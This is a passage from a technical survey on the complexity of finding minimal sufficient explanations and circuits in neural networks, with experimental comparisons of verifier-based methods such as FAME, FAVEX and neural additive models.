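The deletion procedure needs only one check per feature, because sufficiency is monotone. An image of 784 pixels takes 784 checks, whereas more than 10^22 sets of just ten pixels could be a smallest reason. For decision trees, each check takes polynomial time, so finding a subset-minimal reason does too, but finding a smallest one is NP-complete.

For neural networks, the number of checks is small but each one is hard. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls this a main obstacle to provable explanations of larger networks. The problem remains under other definitions of an explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that the decision problems for several causal kinds of explanation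 are coNP-complete, as they are for abductive and contrastive explanations.

Changing the network can help more. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network, and the classifier adds up their outputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) shows that deciding whether the empty set is sufficient is still hard, since a single small network can encode a hard problem. But an algorithm can find the size of a smallest reason with a number of NP queries that grows only linearly with the number of features. The reason is probably the same as for the perceptron. Leaving a feature free can lower the sum by at most the difference between its current contribution and its lowest one, so once a solver has found these differences, it is enough to keep the features with the largest ones. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) relates the problem to reachability, the kind of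 question verifiers answer. Additive models cannot represent interactions between features, so they cannot compute every function that an ordinary network can. Their lower complexity shows that the second-level hardness of the general problem comes from these interactions.

### Sufficient circuits

For circuits, the difficulty depends on how many inputs the circuit has to cover. Adolfi and colleagues analyse multilayer perceptrons in which every unit is a component and left-out units are set to zero. If the circuit only has to match the network on one given input, a single run is enough to test it. Deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most u units is therefore in NP, and they prove that it is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the test includes a "for all" condition, which makes the problem complete for the second level of the polynomial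 hierarchy.

The proof for one input encodes the clique problem in a network. Take a graph with nodes a, b, c and d and edges ab, bc, ac and cd, and ask if it contains a clique of three nodes. The network has a single input unit, which is 1, and then:

- one hidden unit for each node, which copies the input;
- one hidden unit for each edge, which computes relu(u + v – 1) from the units of its two end nodes, so that it is active only if both are;
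- an output unit that adds up the edge units and subtracts 2, so that it is positive only if at least three edges are active.

The whole network has ten units and outputs "true". Suppose we want a circuit of at most eight units with the same output. The input and output units take up two, which leaves six for nodes and edges. At least three must be edge units, so at most three can be node units, and those three nodes must include both ends of all three edges. The only solution is a, b and c with the edges between them, which is the clique. This is easy to see in a small graph, but an efficient method for finding such circuits in all networks would also efficiently find cliques of any size in all graphs.

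Adolfi and colleagues classify many variants of the question, some of which the earlier sections raised.

| Question | One given input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u units? | NP-complete | second-level complete |
| Is there one that is also subset-minimal? | NP-complete | NP-hard, within the second level |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
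| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | P | open |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| How many subset-minimal circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k units? | NP-hard, within the second level | NP-hard, within the second level |
| Can removing at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, within the second level |

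Any NP question can be efficiently translated into whether a logical formula can be true, and programs that answer this, called SAT solvers, often do well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this approach for circuits on a single input. The problem for circuits on all inputs is second-level complete, so it has no such efficient translation unless the second level is no harder than NP.

The search remains hard even when several quantities are small at once. In the clique example, the network has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and weights of at most 1, however large the graph is. The biases and the size of the circuit depend only on the size of the clique. An algorithm that is fast whenever all these quantities are small would therefore quickly find small cliques in large graphs, so the problem is W[1]-hard for all of them together. Limiting depth helps only if width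 is limited too, because the total number of units is then small enough to test every circuit. A more useful exception is checking robustness, meaning whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a chosen group H. If H is small, one can check every subset of it, however large the rest of the network is.

Someone who cannot find the smallest circuit may settle for one that is nearly as small. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation:

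- a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest;
- a circuit as close to the smallest size as one likes, in relative terms, in exchange for more computing time;
- a fast algorithm that is wrong on only a small number of inputs;
- a fast algorithm that uses random choices and is right with high probability on each input;
- an algorithm that is always right and is fast with high probability.

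None of the five works for finding the smallest sufficient circuit, whether the circuit has to cover one input or all of them. The second result rules out an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but does not by itself rule out one that always stays within some fixed factor, such as ten times that size.

### What remains open for circuits

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes polynomial time, because the binary search tests only about log2 n circuits and each test takes one run. The search also takes polynomial time if the left-out units take their values from a given set of other inputs instead of being set to zero. Testing whether a circuit matches the network on all inputs is a coNP problem, and the complexity of finding a quasi-minimal circuit that does so is open.

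The third row of the table is the most important gap for the comparison with constitution, because the regularity theory requires subset-minimal sets but doesn't limit their size. Circuits under zeroing are not monotone, so deleting one unit at a time can stop at a circuit that is only locally minimal, as it did in the XOR network. Adolfi and colleagues neither give an efficient algorithm for finding subset-minimal circuits nor prove that none exists. They prove that counting the subset-minimal circuits for one input is #P-complete, but counting can be hard even when finding one example is easy, so this does not settle whether finding one is hard.

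The gap closes if the left-out units may take any values within given ranges, because one deletion pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit. But each test then requires a verifier. So for the circuits that fit the regularity theory best, the search is easy but the tests are hard. If the left-out units are instead set to zero at a single input, the tests are easy, but the difficulty of the search is unknown.

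### One input or all inputs

The 2020 proofs that finding a smallest reason is hard used networks with a few layers. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, and that the probabilistic kinds of approximation fail there too. However, for networks whose weights have few digits, Barceló and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture, finding the smallest change that flips the output is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6 when the number of changed features is the parameter.

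A global sufficient reason is a set of features S that is a sufficient reason at every input, so the output depends only on S. Requiring sufficiency at every input instead of one made the problem harder for circuits, but it often makes it easier for features. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that finding a smallest global reason is in P for decision trees, where finding a smallest reason for one input is NP-complete. The global problem is also easier for neural networks, but it is harder for linear classifiers.

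Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the related problem of which features one can remove from a fixed decision system without changing any decision. The results explain why the problem for features is easier globally than locally. If every combination of feature values can occur, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set. It contains every feature that matters at least once, meaning that in some case changing only that feature changes the decision. In the power example all three features matter, x1 because of the rows 010 and 110, so the only global reason is {x1, x2, x3}. Since there is only one such set, the "there is" disappears from the question. To refute the claim that k features suffice, one only has to present k + 1 features and, for each, a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. This certificate is short, so the question is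 in coNP. It is no easier than that when a compact program computes the decisions, because checking whether one can remove even a single feature is then coNP-complete.

When some combinations of feature values never occur, there can again be several minimal sufficient sets to choose from. Suppose only the inputs 00 and 11 are possible and they require different decisions. Either feature alone is then enough, so there are two minimal sets. Simas proves that finding a sufficient set of at most a given size is again complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy under such restrictions. The proof is in a preprint and is not among the computer-checked proofs that accompany it. Unlike freely varying features, the units of a network that runs undisturbed also don't take every combination of values. In the six-gate XOR network, only four combinations of gate values occur, and there are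 five minimal sets.

Global reasons tend to include nearly every feature, because a feature that matters in even one case must stay. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax this requirement. For each input x, they take the probability that a random input matching x on S has the same output as x, then average this probability over all x. S is a global reason at threshold δ if the average is at least δ. The table compares this average with the probability at input 110 in the power example, when all eight inputs are equally likely.

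| Fixed features | Probability of the same output at 110 | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| x3 | 25% | 81.3% |
| x1 | 75% | 56.3% |
| x1, x3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| x1, x2 | 100% | 62.5% |
| all three | 100% | 100% |

The probability at a single input can fall when S grows, as the earlier discussion of probabilistic sufficiency showed, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the average never falls. With two possible outputs, a little algebra shows why. Among the inputs that share the same values on S, let p be the fraction with output 1. Two random inputs from this group have the same output with probability p² + (1 – p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller ones, whose values of p may differ. Because p² + (1 – p)² is convex, its average over the smaller groups is at least its value for the whole group.

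Monotonicity again makes deletion reliable. In the example, with a threshold of 80%, the procedure can drop x1 and x2 and stops at {x3}. Bassan and colleagues show that finding a subset-minimal global reason of this kind is in P for decision trees with independent features. Other researchers had shown earlier that the same task is NP-hard for a single input. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the global task is in P for any model that runs efficiently, including neural networks, but the single-input task remains NP-hard.

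Smallest sets are also easier to approximate for global explanations than for a single input. When the features are independent, adding a feature to a set raises the average for sufficient reasons at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. For contrastive explanations, where the average measures how often changing the features in S changes the output, the opposite holds. Because of this, an algorithm that starts from the empty set and keeps adding the most useful feature comes within a provable factor of the smallest global explanation. For contrastive explanations, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dataset. For sufficient reasons, it has an extra term, which can be large when features contribute mainly in combination. For a single input, no efficient algorithm guarantees any bounded factor, even if the dataset contains only one input.

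These results are of limited use for finding minimally sufficient conditions. A computer can evaluate the average efficiently because it only runs the model on combinations of rows from the dataset, so we can't conclude anything about other inputs. An average of 80% also allows the output to change in some of the cases it covers. At 110, for example, {x3} leaves the output unchanged only a quarter of the time. The relaxation also brings back the problem of choosing among minimal reasons. At δ = 1 there is one subset-minimal global reason, but at lower thresholds there can be close to 2^n. Research on the complexity of global reasons continues in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026).

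### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of the problem. The proofs use networks built to encode a graph or a formula. Networks trained on photographs or text are not built for that purpose, so the theorems do not establish how hard the problem is for a typical trained network.

Adolfi and colleagues give several reasons for analyzing the worst case. Researchers know little about the structure of trained networks, so it makes sense to ask first which problems they can solve without assuming any particular structure. Theoretical evidence suggests that heuristics cannot do arbitrarily well on hard problems. Experiments also seem to agree with the theory, since circuits found by automatic searches are often unfaithful, larger than necessary or sensitive to the search settings.

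The experimental evidence is the weakest part of this defence. A circuit found by testing on only three images may fail on nearby images because the test was so small, even if the smallest circuit for those three images were easy to find. Unnecessary components can likewise remain because the search removed one component at a time, so their presence doesn't show that a better search would be slow on that network. The theoretical evidence also has a gap, because even if an efficient algorithm must be wrong on more than a few of all possible networks, its errors could fall mainly on networks that training never produces.

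The objection that training may yield easier cases is not proved either. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Their example is redundancy. If many circuits in a network produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one. But the circuits are then competing explanations, as in the small XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. Redundancy also makes the task longer for the regularity theory, which needs all the minimal sets.

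Barceló and colleagues describe their method's focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for the parameters that determine how difficult a class of models is in practice. They also found that trees are easier than perceptrons for counting but harder for smallest reasons, so complexity gives no single measure of how interpretable a model is.

Hardness affects a verifier's running time but not the correctness of its answers. If the verifier finishes, its proof holds for that network regardless of the worst-case complexity. If it runs out of time, it has neither proved nor refuted that the set is sufficient. A deletion pass can then keep the component it was testing and continue. The set it returns is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

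Another response is to train networks to output a short reason along with each prediction, so that nobody has to search for one afterwards. Bassan and colleagues do this in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*. They argue that because the computation is hard, methods that work on larger networks tend to produce needlessly large sets.

A model's existing structure can also make these sets easier to compute. Simas analysed a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the prediction on all 510 held-out images, but fifteen were needed across all 4^16 (about four billion) possible combinations. He could prove this without checking every combination because each leaf of the tree covers a box of allowed values and has one prediction. A block can be removed without changing any prediction unless two boxes with different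 predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks, so it is enough to compare pairs of leaves. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions where each hidden unit stays either on or off, but there can be very many regions, and the outputs within one region can still differ.

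## How far the computation reaches on trained networks

Hardness theorems don't establish how long a solver takes on a particular trained network, so this has to be measured by experiment. In 2018, the deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues took an average of 53 seconds to explain an image of a digit on networks with 15 or 20 hidden units. Later methods reduce the work in different ways. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons before testing the network. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels with a single calculation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, present FAVEX, a program that carries information over from one test to the next. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* replaces the network with a kind that is easier to explain.

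| Method | Year | Largest network | Average time per explanation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | 2025 | convolutional, about 4.2 million parameters | 20 minutes (2.8 hours on a smaller network for traffic signs) | subset-minimal, if the verifier settles every test |
| FAME | 2026 | ResNet-2B, a little over 100,000 parameters | 32 minutes | no further pixel can go, as far as the bounds can tell |
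| FAVEX | 2026 | convolutional, 17.2 million parameters | 74 minutes (digits), 109 minutes (photographs) | not proved |
| Sorting the features of an additive network | 2026 | one small network per feature | 0.6 to 5.3 minutes | cardinality-minimal |

The times come from different machines, and the FAVEX times for its largest network are averages over only three images. The parameter counts for the first two rows follow from the published layer sizes.

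In all these image experiments, a set of pixels counts as sufficient if fixing it keeps the network's answer the same while the other pixels vary, but only within a distance ε of their actual values. If the answer stays the same even when every pixel varies this much, the empty set is sufficient and there is nothing to explain. Researchers therefore have to choose ε large enough for the answer to change somewhere. For example, De Palma and colleagues' largest digit network had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and they explained its answers using ε = 0.25.

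### Bounds, case splits and time limits

The 2018 experiments used a general-purpose solver on the whole network. Current verifiers mostly work by bounding and branching. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute relu(x), the output is the first minus the second, and x lies between –1 and 1. The output is always 0, and the verifier has to prove that it never falls below –0.3.

The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each unit separately. If two units both lie between 0 and 1, their difference might be as low as –1 according to these ranges, and the proof fails because the method ignores the fact that both units receive the same x.

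A better method keeps x in the formula by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Between –1 and 1, relu(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above sx, for any slope s from 0 to 1. The difference is then at least sx – (x + 1)/2. With s = 0 this bound can still fall to –1, but with s = 1/2 it is –1/2 everywhere. α-CROWN, a widely used family of verifiers, searches for good slopes automatically.

The bound of –1/2 is still too weak, so the verifier branches, treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases. In each case relu(x) is a straight line, so the difference is exactly 0 and the proof succeeds. With many units, the number of cases can double at every split, so in practice the program has a time limit and may return "unknown". A verifier that sometimes does this is called incomplete.

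Tight bounds reduce the number of case splits, and most of the progress on larger networks comes from computing better bounds in parallel on graphics processors. This approach adds a third possible outcome, undecided, which the definition of a minimal sufficient reason doesn't allow for.

### Merging similar neurons

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each test needs by running it on a smaller network. Within each layer, the method finds neurons with similar outputs across the region under test, such as sigmoid units (an older type whose output lies between 0 and 1) that are all close to 1. It removes them and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. The reduced network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's output. If the range for the correct class is above the ranges for all other classes, the set is sufficient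 for the original network too.

The original network can pass a test that the reduced network fails. Suppose we take the earlier network that computes relu(x) – relu(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, and replace the second unit by its range, 0 to 1. At x = 0 the reduced network allows an output of –1, although the true output is 0. A test that requires the output to stay above –0.5 would therefore fail on the reduced network but pass on the original. The method detects this by running the original network on the supposed counterexample. If the original gives the right answer, the method restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the worst case it restores the whole network.

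The deletion procedure otherwise proceeds as before, one pixel at a time. Early tests free only a few pixels, so a very small network is enough for them. Later tests free more pixels and need more neurons.

The experiments used three networks: a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units, a photograph classifier with two convolutional layers, and a traffic-sign classifier. Over 100 images per network, merging cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on the digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 on the photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on the traffic signs. With a time limit, the method finds smaller explanations. After 100 seconds on a digit, it had reduced the explanation to 204 of 784 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion on the original network.

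On the digits, keeping the network at a fixed reduced size does worse than refinement. With the same time limit, the average explanation had 507 pixels when the method kept 10% of the neurons, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%. With a very small network the method is fast but proves little, and with a large one it proves more but runs out of time. On the photographs, a fixed 70% gave almost the same result as refinement, 311 pixels against 308.

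Any set that passes verification on a reduced network is also sufficient for the original, so the guarantee of sufficiency still holds. The proof of minimality assumes that once the method has restored the whole network, the verifier either proves the set sufficient or finds a genuine counterexample. This is always possible in principle for ReLU networks, but two of the three networks here use sigmoid units, for which verifiers usually compute only bounds.

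The same experiments tested sets from two sampling methods, Anchor and SIS. Of Anchor's and SIS's sets, respectively, 25% and 22% were sufficient on the digits, 3% and 0% on the photographs, and 17% and 6% on the traffic signs. Ignatiev and colleagues had found the same weakness with boosted trees, so it is not limited to one type of model.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Even if a verifier shows that x1 and x2 can each vary alone without changing the prediction, varying both together may change it. Deletion therefore normally tests pixels in sequence. FAME avoids this by using the linear bounds behind the verifier's result, as well as the result itself.

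The power network at 111 shows how. The value before the final step is h1 + x3 – 0.5, with h1 = relu(x1 + x2 – 1). If all three inputs may vary between 0 and 1, the sum inside the ReLU lies between –1 and 1, so h1 is at least s(x1 + x2 – 1) for any slope s from 0 to 1. Two choices of slope give different results:

- With s = 1, the value is at least x1 + x2 + x3 – 1.5. At 111 this bound is 1.5, which serves as a budget. Letting any one feature fall to 0 costs 1, so the budget pays for one feature and two stay fixed.
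- With s = 0, the value is at least x3 – 0.5. The budget is 0.5, and x1 and x2 cost nothing, so FAME can free both at once. Only x3 stays fixed, which is the smallest reason.

Once the bounds are known, freeing a given feature always uses up the same amount of the budget, so one calculation can free a whole batch of features, with no need to choose an order. With several classes there is one budget for each wrong class, and finding the largest batch that fits every budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues instead repeatedly free the feature that uses up the smallest share of any budget. In a single round, this rule was about 9 to 13 times faster than an exact solver, and its sets were larger by fewer than ten pixels on average.

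Bounds over the whole neighbourhood are often too loose to free any pixels. FAME therefore computes them for images that differ from the original in at most m pixels. If these bounds let it free a batch of at most m pixels, the result is valid, because varying that batch changes at most m pixels. It then keeps the batch free, allows m more pixels to change, recomputes the bounds and looks for another batch.

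Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a leading program for finding minimal explanations that uses a slower but exact verifier. They also used VeriX+ to reduce the sets FAME returned to minimal ones. Each cell below gives the average number of fixed pixels and the time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 in 13.9 s | 225.1 in 8.8 s | 224.4 in 13.7 s |
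| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 in 56.7 s | 122.1 in 5.6 s | 113.5 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 in 56.2 s | 332.7 in 5.3 s | 332.7 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 in 185.0 s | 322.4 in 7.4 s | 322.4 in 138.1 s |

The headline speed-up of 25 times comes from the last row, where FAME takes 7.4 seconds to find a set that is not proved minimal and VeriX+ takes 185 seconds to find one that is. When FAME's set also has to be minimal, it takes 138 seconds, about a quarter less than VeriX+. The claim that FAME "consistently" gives smaller explanations does not hold for the third row. FAME's set can be smaller than VeriX+'s only because minimal sets differ in size, and VeriX+ stops at whichever one its order leads to.

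FAME leaves little for the exact verifier to remove on these networks. Running VeriX+ afterwards shortened the sets by 8.6 pixels on the second network and by less than one on the others. Boumazouza and colleagues report a much larger "distance to minimality", 44 and 104 pixels on the two digit networks. Those figures seem to be counts of the pixels still in doubt before VeriX+ ran, not of the pixels it removed.

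The networks were small, however, with only 20 ReLU units each according to their layer lists, though the paper describes them as medium to large. The harder test was ResNet-2B, a network for photographs. It has two residual blocks, each of which adds its input back to its output. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated refinement freed 476 in 32 minutes. The complete procedure adds a final check of individual pixels, so it should free at least as many, but its reported average is only 241. The two averages may cover different images. The explanation fixes about half of the picture if 476 is right, and about three quarters if 241 is right.

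FAME's sets are always sufficient, because the bounds are valid. They are minimal only in that the bounds cannot justify freeing any other single pixel. Sufficiency is monotone, but a test based on bounds need not be, because recomputing the bounds for a larger group of free pixels may tighten them. The larger group can then pass where a smaller one failed. Deletion had the same problem with circuits, but for features the verifier causes it rather than the definition.

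### Setting the undecided pixels apart

De Palma and colleagues ran the standard deletion procedure on a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units, limiting each test to 60 seconds. The procedure took four hours on each image of a digit and seven on each photograph, and it never found a counterexample. The final sets averaged 452 pixels for the digits and 731 for the photographs, and every pixel in them was kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

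When a test times out, the standard procedure keeps the undecided pixel fixed in all later tests, whereas FAVEX marks it "unknown" and lets it vary. Letting it vary enlarges the region under test, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and finding one ends a test early. The result consists of the pixels for which the search found a counterexample and those that remain undecided.

| Network and images | Standard: pixels | Standard: time | FAVEX: counterexample found | FAVEX: undecided | FAVEX: time |
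|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 3 layers, photographs | 461 | 2.5 h | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 7 layers, digits | 452 | 4.0 h | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 7 layers, photographs | 731 | 7.1 h | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

Both columns for the standard procedure also come from the FAVEX program, so the difference comes only from how timeouts are treated. The two parts of a FAVEX set are always sufficient together, because the verifier has proved that the remaining pixels can vary without changing the prediction.

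De Palma and colleagues call these sets "verifier-optimal" and regard the pixels with counterexamples as more important, but neither description is fully reliable. They define a set as verifier-optimal only if the verifier cannot prove it sufficient after any single feature is removed. The set in their introductory example, a classifier of breast tumours with nine features, does not meet this condition. In the standard run, the verifier proved that x8 could vary together with x1 to x5. In the FAVEX run, it left x7 undecided and let it vary too, then found a counterexample when x8 also varied, and so kept x8. The final set is {x6, x7, x8, x9}, although the verifier had already shown that x8 could be removed.

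The power example at 111 shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the program tests x3, x1 and x2 in that order, and the verifier runs out of time on x3. The standard procedure keeps x3 fixed, finds that x1 and x2 can then vary, and returns {x3}, the smallest reason. FAVEX lets x3 vary as an unknown, so it finds the counterexample 010 when x1 is free and 100 when x2 is free, and returns all three features. It labels x1 and x2 "counterfactual" and x3 undecided, even though x3 is sufficient by itself.

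The counterfactual pixels have a precise meaning in one case. If a stronger verifier later proved that all the undecided pixels can vary together with the free ones without changing the prediction, the counterfactual pixels would be sufficient on their own. They would also be subset-minimal, because each already has a counterexample over that same region.

FAVEX also shortens the tests. It begins with large groups of pixels and halves any group that fails, as VeriX+ does. It remembers which case splits settled the previous test and starts the next one from them. It also reuses the input that came closest to a counterexample in an earlier test. For example, at 111, freeing x1 cannot cause a power cut, but the input 011 comes closest to one. When the program next frees x3, it keeps x1 at 0 and varies only x3, which leads directly to the counterexample 010. Once a single pixel has failed, the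 program stops halving and tests the remaining pixels one at a time. The table shows the average time in seconds as each technique is added to the previous ones.

| Procedure | Traffic signs, 100 ReLU units | Digits, about 230,000 ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688 | 7,980 |
| Halving groups | 477 | 9,165 |
| … and reusing case splits | 275 | 9,116 |
| … and reusing near misses | 55 | 5,407 |
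| … and stopping the halving early | 30 | 4,447 |

The total saving is a factor of 23 on the small network but less than a factor of two on the large one, where halving alone slows the program down. Groups of pixels rarely pass when more than half of the image has to stay fixed, so the program wastes time on tests that fail. Reusing case splits also stops helping, probably because with so many units a split that was useful in one test is seldom useful in the next.

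### Networks built to be explained

In a neural additive model, finding a smallest reason requires knowing how far each feature's own small network could lower the total if that feature were free to vary. Suppose the total is 2.0 for a given input and must stay at or above 0, and that x1, x2 and x3 could lower it by at most 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Freeing x2 and x3 lowers the total by at most 1.9, so {x1} is sufficient. A deletion pass that starts with x1 would free it, be unable to free either of the others, and return the larger reason {x2, x3}.

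*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* turns this into an algorithm for networks where each feature's greatest possible loss isn't known exactly. The verifier finds a lower and an upper bound on each loss and tightens them until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to rank the features. It can do this for all features in parallel, working on a single-input network for each. A binary search through the ranking then finds how many features, starting from the one with the greatest possible loss, must stay fixed.

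The binary search needs only about log2 n tests of the full model, where n is the number of features. The claim that the number of queries is logarithmic refers only to these tests. Ranking the features takes many more queries to the small networks, and the number grows when two losses are nearly equal, because the brackets have to become very narrow. For ReLU components, the total still grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description.

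The experiments used three tables of medical and credit data and compared the algorithm with deletion in two orders, alphabetical and by sensitivity.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Deletion, alphabetical | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

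The new algorithm provably returns the smallest possible sets, which no method in this section is guaranteed to do for an ordinary network. It was slower on the loan data, but the faster deletion runs returned sets about two or three times as large.

Sampling did not reliably replace the verifier on additive models, even though these models are supposed to be easy to read from a plot of each feature's function. When the paper replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the resulting sets were smaller and took only five to seven seconds to compute, but just 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the loan data passed a check by the verifier. A narrow dip between two sample points is enough to make a set insufficient, even for a function of one variable.

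In a monotonic network, the output never falls when an input rises, so checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes only two runs. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still hard because the features interact. In an additive network, checking a set is hard but choosing a smallest one is easy.

The networks of Bassan, Eliav and Gur output a short reason with each prediction and can still model interactions. But the reason is itself a prediction and comes without a proof. A verifier can check that it is sufficient with one test, and that it is subset-minimal with one more test per feature in the reason. A ten-pixel reason therefore needs eleven tests, while deletion on a digit needs 784. Training can greatly reduce the number of tests, but the remaining ones leave nearly all the pixels free, and these are the hardest tests.

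### Transformers

The image networks in these experiments are all fully connected or convolutional. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues come from image networks with at most 72 components. Nobody seems to have published a certified sufficient circuit for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

For language models, researchers have circuits that agree with the whole model on a sample of prompts, such as ACDC's 68 connections in GPT-2 Small. This agreement supports at most a statistical claim. Researchers usually generate such prompts from a few sentence patterns, so even that claim would cover only a small part of the model's use.

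Proofs are harder to get for transformers, partly because of attention. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier word, then multiplies other activations by those weights. A verifier can split a ReLU network into cases by the sign of each ReLU's input, and the network is linear in each case. But no number of these splits makes a product of two activations linear. The verifier can still bound the product, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an exact answer.

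Language models also have many non-linear units. According to De Palma and colleagues, the difficulty of a test depends mainly on how many units behave non-linearly. Their largest network has about 230,000 non-linear units. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, applies 36,864 to every word or word fragment, so a prompt of seven fragments exceeds that total even without counting attention. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, seven times as many as the largest network in the table. The largest openly available language models have around a trillion, some 60,000 times as many as that network.

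Words also have no natural neighbourhood, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be darkened. It can only be replaced by another word. Boumazouza and colleagues suggest encoding a categorical feature as a list of numbers, one for each possible value, with 1 for the actual value and 0 for the rest. The verifier frees the feature by letting every entry range from 0 to 1. This region includes every genuine replacement, so a proof remains valid, but it also includes inputs that are half one word and half another, or no word at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, almost all of the region consists of inputs that can never occur, and the network may well give a different answer on some of them.

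The number of tests would also matter for circuits. Hadad and colleagues' certified search on photographs took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a single deletion pass over the roughly 32,000 connections of GPT-2 Small would take about 15 days. That is acceptable for a widely studied model, but the rate is unrealistically fast because each test would involve a far larger network.

### Loose bounds, large sets and many tests

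A digit has 784 pixels and a small photograph 1,024, and FAVEX took only about six seconds per pixel on its largest network, so the number of tests is not the main difficulty for image networks. Methods that reduce the number of tests, such as halving, helped a lot on small networks but not at all on that one.

The bounds are a much greater problem. On the seven-layer network for digits, FAVEX left 249 pixels undecided, more than half of those it reported. On ResNet-2B, the first bounds freed about five pixels, and tightening them over smaller regions freed nearly a hundred times as many without any change to the network. These are also favourable cases, because the three- and seven-layer FAVEX networks had been trained to be easier to verify, and ResNet-2B had been trained against adversarial changes to its inputs. An ordinary dense network of the same size would probably leave more pixels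 undecided.

Better bounds would not make the sets small, though. At best, a stronger verifier would show that every undecided pixel in the FAVEX sets can vary, and the sets would shrink to the pixels with counterexamples, which make up 26% of a digit and 46% of a photograph. Even on the networks with 20 ReLU units, for which VeriX+ can prove minimality, the sets contained 20% to 36% of the pixels of a digit. These figures are for subset-minimal sets found by testing the pixels in one particular order, and the smallest sets may be smaller. On the seven-layer network for digits, changing the order raised the average size of the FAVEX sets from 429 to 552 pixels.

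The size of a set also depends on ε, and no setting is clearly right. A smaller ε gives smaller sets but a weaker claim, and once ε is small enough that the network is robust, the set is empty. Over the full range of pixel values, the pixels in a set would have to guarantee the output for every image that shares them, including images that look like noise. A large proved set may therefore correctly describe a dense network, whose output depends on hundreds of pixels at once. A better verifier would confirm this sooner, but at a given ε, only a different network, such as an additive one, could have a smaller minimum set.
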